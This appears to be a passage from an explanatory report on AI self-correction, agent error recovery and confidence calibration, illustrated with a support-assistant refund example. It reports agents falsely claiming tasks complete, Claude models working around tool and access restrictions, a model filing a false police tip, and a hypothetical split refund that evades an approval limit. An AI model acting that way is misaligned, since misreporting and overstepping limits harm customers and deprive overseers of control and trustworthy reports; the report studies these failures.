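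Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models across the two versions of each problem and found a pattern that distinguishes the model's turn from the user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the user's side raised its correction rate on its own school maths errors from 2% to as much as 31%, still less than half of the 65% it achieved on the user's errors. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" improved correction without moving the activity along this pattern, so the turn label is only one of the things limiting correction.

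These results appear to conflict with the experiment on gardening conversations by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in which labels made almost no difference to how gpt-oss-20b processed its own reasoning. But gpt-oss-20b was also one of the exceptions here, with no significant gain from any outside label. The earlier experiment also used passages with a recognisable style, whereas a bare sum such as "5 × 16 = 96" has hardly any style for a model to recognise.

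Newer models also rate their own work leniently, including real outputs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5, to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The position of the text mattered more than telling a model "you wrote this", which made little difference.

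The researchers measured how well the model's ratings separated working code from failing code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the code came from a user, 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn and 0.89 when it rated code in the same turn. The bias was strongest for work the model had produced itself and much weaker for work that someone else had placed in its turn. Labels therefore can't fully explain the bias, and tests with planted errors may understate how leniently a model treats its own errors.

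Training data and labels are largely compatible explanations, because training teaches a model what to do with text under each label. Chen and colleagues suspect that their effect comes from training that rewards models for responding to other people's messages. The practical advice is the same under either explanation. After an assistant works out a refund, for example, the operator should give it the calculation in a new conversation, as somebody else's work to check. This takes one extra call to the model and will help only with errors the model can recognise.

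An operator should also avoid instructions that discourage a model from checking the information it is given. Chen and colleagues planted a false claim in problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and measured how often the model adopted it. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. When the outside claim was supplied as a memory, adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate to 70%. An instruction such as "the account record is always right", which an operator might write for good reasons, could have a similar effect.

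### Do stronger models correct themselves better?

On 500 of the harder problems from a school maths test, Li found that the strongest model repaired a smaller share of its errors than two weaker ones. If missing ability is part of the problem, the strongest model should have done better. DeepSeek's chat model solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt but repaired only 5 of its 30 errors (17%) when asked to check. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%).

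Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. However, the models classified their own errors, which is a questionable method in a study of whether models can find their errors.

The finding is weak for other reasons too. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. Each model also worked on its own errors. A strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so the problems it gets wrong are bound to be harder. DeepSeek also remained far more accurate overall. Even if checking had turned no right answers into wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would have had 123 wrong answers and DeepSeek 25.

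Li's more useful finding is that one model can detect far more of its errors than another without repairing more of them. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired 29%, presumably by solving the problems again without identifying the errors. The detection rates should be read with caution because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

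Li also had the models locate their own errors and then use the location as a hint. Both weaker models did worse with the hint, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8, which contradicts the abstract's claim that hints hurt every model. Tyen and colleagues found that hints helped, but they supplied the true location. A wrong hint can send the model to the wrong step, so an assistant that locates errors badly may do better to start again from the customer's original question.

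### Reasoning models and the models of late 2026

Reasoning models correct their own errors much more often without prompting than other models do. Their training rewards them for reaching right answers, and they often go back over their own steps. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors more often than the user's. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79.3%.

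Reasoning greatly reduces the problem in some models but does not remove it from all of them. In the role-label experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the false claim in all 57 trials, including those in which the claim appeared only in its own reasoning. Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning on, rejected it in only 53% of baseline trials and 83% of trials in which the claim appeared as a memory. Khullar and colleagues found that giving models more room to reason did not consistently make them stricter about their own work.

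Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blind-spot or role-label tests on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a specialised engineering task. Each model had to choose the best of four designs for a computer system with the help of a simulator. The researchers had put one flaw in the simulator. In half of the problems the flaw led it to recommend the wrong design, and in the other half its recommendation was still right. After choosing, and without any feedback, the model had to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered.

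The table shows what the review did to 174 choices by each of five models.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong choices fixed | Right choices spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 | 4 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |

Across all 13 models, the review corrected 179 wrong choices and made 50 right ones wrong. GPT-6 Astra corrected two thirds of its wrong choices and changed only one right choice to a wrong one, a far better ratio than GPT-4's in 2023. GPT-5.6 Terra made almost as many choices wrong as it corrected. An operator who counted only the corrections would badly overrate some of these models.

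Part of the gain may have come from the review's setup rather than from self-correction, because the models could now open files they had skipped and the request directed their attention to flaws in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in 4% of its first attempts but in 80% of conversations overall. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second attempt from scratch, and they caution that their results do not measure self-correction in general.

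Even when the model correctly identified the flaw, it still chose the wrong design in about a quarter of those replies, sometimes by rejecting a recommendation that the flaw had not affected. A support assistant could make the same kind of mistake if it noticed a misspelt street name in a customer's record and refused a refund she was clearly entitled to.

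## Do AI agents notice when an action has gone wrong?

A model checking its own arithmetic has only its own text to go on, but an agent that acts also gets responses from the software it uses. Suppose the assistant requests the customer's $80 refund for her five shirts, and the payment system rejects it because her card has expired. The assistant can find out that the refund failed just by reading the response, without having to doubt its own work.

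Suppose the assistant enters the account number of another customer with the same surname. The payment system accepts the number, pays out the $80 and returns a confirmation. The customer with the shirts gets nothing, but to the assistant the refund looks successful. This is a silent failure, because the agent receives no signal that something went wrong, unlike a visible failure such as the rejected refund. In the Instagram takeovers, a reset link sent to a thief would have looked to the assistant like any other completed reset.

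As with the password reset, clearer tool output can make a silent failure visible. If the confirmation names the recipient as well as the amount, the assistant has evidence of the mistake, though it still has to check the name.

### How often agents repair their errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 agent trajectories and found 1,403 errors. The agents made all of these errors while working, so the results avoid the doubts that surround errors planted by researchers. In 986 of the trajectories, an agent operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard to browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, or move between applications. In the other 273, an agent carried out tasks on websites.

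For each error, the researchers looked for three moments. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or starts to correct it specifically. Recovery is the first step where the system's state meets a criterion written for that error, such as the right text being in the right field. In one trajectory, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search.

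Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first labelled the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every label by hand. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trajectory again and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgement. Both the models and the researchers could also miss an error that left no trace in the record, so the study probably covers visible failures better than silent ones.

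Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks. The web tasks used a different model and different software, so the gap doesn't show that websites are harder to work with. The web records also lacked screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some repairs. The table breaks the results down by model, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

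| Model and tasks | Trajectories | Errors | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired the largest share of its errors, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer uncorrected because it made fewer. An operator who compares assistants by how well they recover could therefore choose one that leaves more errors uncorrected.

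All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and the GPT-5 trajectories date from August 2025. On tasks in which all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%, compared with 43.8% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that trend has continued, current models repair more than any model in the table, but the study does not include them.

When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly. The median time from onset to recovery was two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, although the slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents typically recognised the error about one step after it occurred. We would expect this if most of these errors were visible, since an agent that types into the wrong field sees the result in its next screenshot. The medians exclude errors that agents never repaired, so an operator can't use them to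 decide how long to wait for a repair before giving up.

Recovery also doesn't prove that the agent noticed the error. Of the 725 repaired errors, 172 had no identifiable moment of recognition. In one example from Duan and colleagues, an agent keeps switching between two product pages after it has seen that only one of the products meets the requirements. It eventually selects that product, which ends the loop, but it never mentions the loop or tries to end it. The other 553 repairs, 39% of all errors, showed visible signs of recognition. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because agents may have recognised other errors that they failed to repair.

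Most of the errors in the study's examples were also easy to undo. An agent can retype a city or reopen a page two steps later and still get the same result, but by then the money from a refund paid to a stranger has gone. For a support assistant, the recovery rates are therefore most relevant to work such as looking up orders and filling in forms, and much less relevant to payments.

Agents often repeated a type of error that they had already repaired. Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every later error in the same trajectory, and in 200 of the 613 pairs the two errors were of the same type. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% of the other pairs. The researchers suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from the earlier repair, though any such learning had not prevented the later error. Their explanation is plausible, but an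 error that an agent has repaired once is likely to be of an easy type, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

### Why partial repair helped so little

Repairing errors helps the customer only if the agent also completes the task. Among the 727 trajectories that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

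The main reason is probably that a task usually succeeds only if every part is right. To refund the shirts, the assistant must find the right order, calculate the right amount and pay it into the right account. If it gets both the amount and the account wrong but corrects only the amount, the $80 refund still goes to a stranger. Duan and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, saying that unresolved errors continue to obstruct the work.

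A trajectory needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, but only one to fall into either of the other groups, so the partly repaired trajectories probably include more long and difficult tasks. This could explain why they did no better than trajectories without any repairs, so the figures don't show that partial repair is useless. Full repair may also help less than the 60.0% suggests, because an agent is more likely both to repair its errors and to finish when the task is easy.

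In this study, agents that had corrected some of their slips but not others still failed 82% of the time. This is a reason for caution, because customers may trust an assistant more after watching it correct a slip.

Since agents repair many errors unaided, an operator might want to step in only for the rest. Duan and colleagues built a program that reads up to five steps ending at the error and predicts whether the agent will repair it. The program identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left unrepaired, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5. About three in ten of its warnings were for errors that the agent went on to repair. The researchers told the program which step contained the error. A support system would first have to find that step itself, which is difficult when failures are silent. The researchers also didn't test whether stepping in after a warning would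 have made the tasks succeed.

### Tasks reported as done

An agent that misses a silent failure usually reports success. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, files and access to a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Some agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent that ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone, but it had deleted only its own local email setup. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website,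 where Ash's owner saw it.

The local deletion had worked, so Ash received no sign of failure. The obvious way to check the claim was to open the mailbox, but Ash had just removed its own access to it. The owner noticed the failure because he could still log in another way, and he had to reinstall Ash's email by hand. The next day, Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in an account of the episode that it posted on a social network for AI agents.

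Incomplete work can be as hard to spot as work that failed. A researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, to list all emails received within a 12-hour window, and it listed six. When the researcher told it to cross-check, it returned 18. Nothing in the first list indicated that 12 emails were missing, and the omission was discovered only because the researcher asked for a check.

The software that ran the agents also failed silently. It was supposed to prompt each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and it suppressed the agent's reply when nothing did. These check-ins and other scheduled jobs often failed to run, and an owner could not tell from the silence whether the agent had checked.

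Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Their participants were trying to cause trouble, and the software was at an early stage. However, false reports of completion also occur in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts misleading claims that programming agents made about their own work. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. The percentage covers only misleading claims, so it does not measure how common misleading reports are.

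One of these agents had to update a change that an outside contributor had proposed to a project. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, which the proposal was linked to, so the proposal remained unchanged. The agent had accurate confirmation that the code worked and the files had uploaded, but nothing showed whether they had gone to the right place. The same kind of failure occurs when an agent sends a refund to the wrong account.

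In other cases the agent has the relevant information but leaves it out of its report. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), programming agents could supply 93.6% of the tested details about the state of their task when asked directly, but their reports conveyed only 52.0%. The gap remained for details that mattered to a supervisor's decisions. Reports rewritten with the help of the full record conveyed more at about the same length, so limited space doesn't fully explain the omissions.

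Asking the agent is therefore worthwhile, but the supervisor has to know what to ask, and nobody can anticipate every workaround or abandoned assumption. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tested whether agents report their progress correctly, found that a direct question often brought out a missing report but did not correct a wrong one.

The same study found that agents more often falsely reported that a task was complete when, partway through, the researchers removed the tool needed for the next step and added a note that another system would handle it. The rate of false reports rose in all nine deployments tested, by between 9 and 88 percentage points. The researchers caution that an agent may have used "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, which would be true. But a customer would hardly read it that way if an assistant told her that her refund was complete after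 only passing it to the finance department. She would stop chasing it, and if finance never paid, she wouldn't find out until she checked her account.

### Failures that came to light later

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

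The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders, and filled in the form as though it were a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's report, that the site contained no description of a suspect.

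Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model had probably succeeded at the assigned task, since it had come up with something to do on the page and done it. The evidence of a mistake was in the model's own text, which described a memory of events the model could not have witnessed, and no tool would have returned an error for that.

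The police didn't notice the tip either. Their website marked it as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets such information and didn't harm the investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic found it during an internal review of Claude's behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after being told. The police called the delay unacceptable.

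Anthropic stopped the automated testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests and switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A later review can find only what is in the records it covers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic had missed it when scanning about 141,000 transcripts because the scan left out the relevant set, which staff came across in August while preparing transcripts for an outside organisation.

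Exposed data can go unnoticed for a similar reason. In March 2026 an internal AI agent at Meta exposed user data. When too many people have access to a file, it still opens normally for those entitled to see it, and nobody receives an error message. An agent that only tests whether the file opens will therefore miss the problem. To detect it, somebody has to test whether people who shouldn't see the file can open it.

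### When the signal is a refusal

Many of the other cases in Anthropic's report were not silent. The company attributes most of them to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A model that uses a link-shortening service because its tool won't fetch a page has responded to the obstacle, but it has treated a limit as a fault to be repaired.

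This complicates the recovery rates. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired if the agent finds a valid alternative path, which is clearly what the user wants when a page won't load. But suppose an assistant may refund at most $100 without a manager's approval, and a customer is owed $160. The payment system rejects a $160 refund, so the assistant sends two payments of $80. The customer has her money, and the log shows a failed call followed by two successful ones, which looks like a quick recovery even though no manager approved the refund.

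The assistant can respond properly only if it can tell a technical fault from a decision someone has made. A reply stating that the refund exceeds the limit and needs a manager's approval makes the difference clear and shows the next step, which a bare error code doesn't do. Anthropic's cases suggest that a model may still try to get around the limit, so the payment system should apply it to the total refunded on an order.

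## Does an assistant's stated confidence show when it is wrong?

When an assistant reports a refund as complete, the operator could ask how sure it is that the money went to the right customer. If the answer were reliable, staff could check only the doubtful cases. Models will readily give a number, such as 90%, but that number may be too high on average, or just as high when the refund went to the wrong customer as when it went to the right one.

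Operators of commercial models often have nothing better to go on than the assistant's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two alternatives. One uses the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes, but most leading models don't consistently provide these. The other runs the same task several times and measures how far the results agree, which is expensive for long tasks. Repetition can also do harm, since an assistant that repeats a refund to check for agreement may pay the customer twice.

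### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Suppose an assistant answers 100 support tickets. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 60% for the other 40 and gets 20 right, which is 50%. The expected calibration error, or calibration error for short, takes the gap in each group and weights it by the group's share of the tickets:

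0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

Real confidence figures take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, for example ten of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins affects the result and can change which method looks best.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome over all tickets, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A right answer at 90% confidence gives a squared difference of 0.01 and a wrong one gives 0.81, so confident errors raise the score sharply. The score for the 100 tickets is 0.23, and lower is better.

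Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 65 successes and 35 failures, which make 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has higher confidence in 900 pairs and ties in 1,075, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) ÷ 2,275, or 0.63.

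The table compares this assistant with two others that also get 65 of the 100 tickets right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 tickets, 60% for 40 (the example) | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| 65% for every ticket | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 90% for every right answer, 80% for every wrong one | 0.35 | 0.231 | 1.00 |

The assistants have almost identical Brier scores but differ greatly in how much they would help staff find errors. If staff checked the 40 tickets with lower stated confidence in the example, they would find 20 of the 35 errors, compared with an average of 14 if they picked 40 tickets at random. The assistant that always states 65% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which tickets to check. The worst-calibrated assistant is the most useful, because staff would find all 35 errors by checking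 every ticket marked 80%.

An operator therefore needs both measures. Calibration matters for estimating how many of next month's tickets will go wrong, and discrimination for finding them.

### How often models guess

An assistant can also show doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, allows this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined.

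In late 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer when they failed to give a fully correct one. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort had the best accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of the model's answers were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. Its rate was therefore roughly 57%, although rounding allows anything from 51 to 63%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported in September, using an earlier version of the test, that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

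Models' net scores have improved quickly. At the test's launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only 4 of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored 13. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder version, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

A model can have a low guessing rate and still answer few questions correctly. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. If customers asked 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, Claude Fable 5.2 would answer about 790 correctly and 120 wrongly. A model that answered half correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would give only 20 wrong answers, but would leave 480 questions without a proper answer. Which is better depends on how serious a wrong answer is and how many staff are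 available. Support assistants can also look up company documents such as the refund policy, so a test of recall exaggerates the problem for questions those documents answer.

Results for stated percentages are similarly mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, so good confidence estimates are possible on multiple-choice questions. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (2026) found that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, rated nearly all its answers to telecom questions, right or wrong, 4 or 5, the top of its confidence scale.

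### Estimates before, during and after the work

Doing a task may not help a chatbot judge its performance, though it helps people to some extent. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment with trivia questions, forecasts and hand-drawn sketches. Both people and chatbots were overconfident at first. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots did not. One version of Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

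In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a closer test of agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They took 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files but could not run the code or the tests.

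The researchers collected these estimates at several points:

- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps
- after the work, from the finished change.

They also repeated the final review with an instruction to look for bugs first. The table shows each model's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets. Some averages are calculated from the reported gap between estimate and success rate.

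| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were heavily overconfident. After attempting the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate but had solved only 22% of them. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

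Estimates made after the work barely helped to find the failures, with AUROC values of 0.51 to 0.58, close to chance. Estimates made before the work did slightly better for every model, although the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because it doubted that anyone could work out the exact name of a browser setting from the available code. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

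This explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 tasks and at most 35 successes per model, the AUROC estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 overlap just as widely. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant, although the overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance.

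Confidence estimates fell during the work, but about equally whether the agent was heading for success or failure, so the decline is little evidence of self-monitoring. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and its estimates declined in 97% of tasks. The averages for its successful and failed tasks stayed within five percentage points of each other, and its estimates fell slightly further in the tasks it solved. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few to be sure.

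A support assistant with the same habit would become less and less confident as any long case went on. If the operator passed each case to a person once confidence fell below 30%, staff would receive mostly long cases, and those cases would include no more failures than expected for their length.

### When looking for bugs adds information

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points and reduced the calibration error for all three models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the error fell from 0.37 to 0.24. Sometimes the reviewer found a real fault. One task required a website to display an extra identifier, and the solution, which failed, added a single line to request it. The ordinary reviewer gave the solution an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would drop the identifier before anyone saw it, and gave the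 solution a 25% chance.

But an overconfident reviewer can improve its calibration without finding any errors. If every estimate for the same 100 support tickets is lowered by 15 points, so that 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 45%, the calibration error falls from 0.13 to 0.02 but the AUROC stays at 0.63. Staff still can't identify any wrong tickets that they couldn't identify before. The instruction adds information only if it lowers the estimates for failures more than those for successes.

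Kaddour and colleagues checked this separately for each model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for solved tasks and 12 for failed ones, so it had only become more pessimistic overall. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed tasks than for solved ones, Gemini 3 Pro by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 16 compared with 8. These differences suggest that the reviewers found real faults, but neither is statistically significant. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

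Agreement among several models is weak evidence when they share a bias. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, because all three usually expected success. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. An operator who treated three confident answers as three independent checks would be misled.

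### From single steps to a whole case

An assistant might judge single steps better than whole tasks. It could state its confidence in finding the account, calculating the refund and making the payment, and the operator could multiply these figures to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. If a case has ten independent steps and the assistant succeeds at each 98% of the time, it will complete the whole case only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

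However, the steps in a support case are rarely independent. If the assistant opens the wrong customer's account, every later step is likely to be wrong too. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50%. If heads makes one succeed and tails the other, it is 0%. In all these cases, a stated confidence of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated.

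For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps are each 90% reliable, multiplication gives 81% for both together, but a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the true figure to 85.5%. For ten steps at 98%, multiplication gives 82%, near the bottom of a range that runs from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 98%, if they always do. Multiplication therefore underestimates the assistant's reliability when errors cluster, as they do after a wrong account number.

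Lin and colleagues tested an agent running on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores. The agent completed its first 20 steps without a wrong move in 62% of runs, compared with the 49% predicted by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps.

Overconfidence in individual steps is a much greater danger than correlation between errors. If an assistant states 98% confidence for each of ten independent steps but succeeds at each only 90% of the time, it completes the whole case in 35% of attempts, not the 82% its stated confidence implies. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the only condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers affected the result about ten times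 as much as the correlation did.

Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the case, but agents can recover from an error. In the household tests run by Lin and colleagues, agents recovered from their first error in about six runs out of ten, but completed the task in at most one in ten. They had often used too many of their 50 permitted steps to finish.

### Comparing confidence with a step count

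To be worth collecting, stated confidence should predict failure better than something an operator can already observe. Lin and colleagues asked each agent at every step how likely it was to eventually succeed, then compared the answers with a formula that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. The agents either answered questions by searching a set of documents, usually in about three steps, or did household tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

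| Model and task | Stated confidence: calibration error | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step count: calibration error | Step count: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On the questions, stated confidence and step count predicted failure about equally well, and the differences could be due to chance. On the household tasks, step count was clearly better. Agents averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, but averaged 46 steps on the hardest type and succeeded 14% of the time, so a long run was a bad sign whatever confidence the agent stated.

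Llama-3.1-8B tended to state higher confidence when it was about to fail. Its AUROC was 0.293, well below chance, so an operator would have predicted failures better by reversing its confidence ranking. In the last ten steps before the limit, its stated chance of success exceeded the real one by 83 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours the step count. Lin and colleagues fitted the formula to real outcomes, which helps its calibration. They also scored every step, so a failed run of 50 steps counts about three times as much as a quick success. The models in the table are also small or old. On the same questions, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its successes and failures significantly better than the step count did, because nearly all its runs were short. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.248.

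In all four sets of runs, agents were most overconfident towards the end. This is a problem for support, because an assistant closes the ticket or sends the money at the end of a case. An average over all steps can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident early in its runs and overconfident later, so the errors partly cancelled out in its average confidence.

### Can recalibration repair it?

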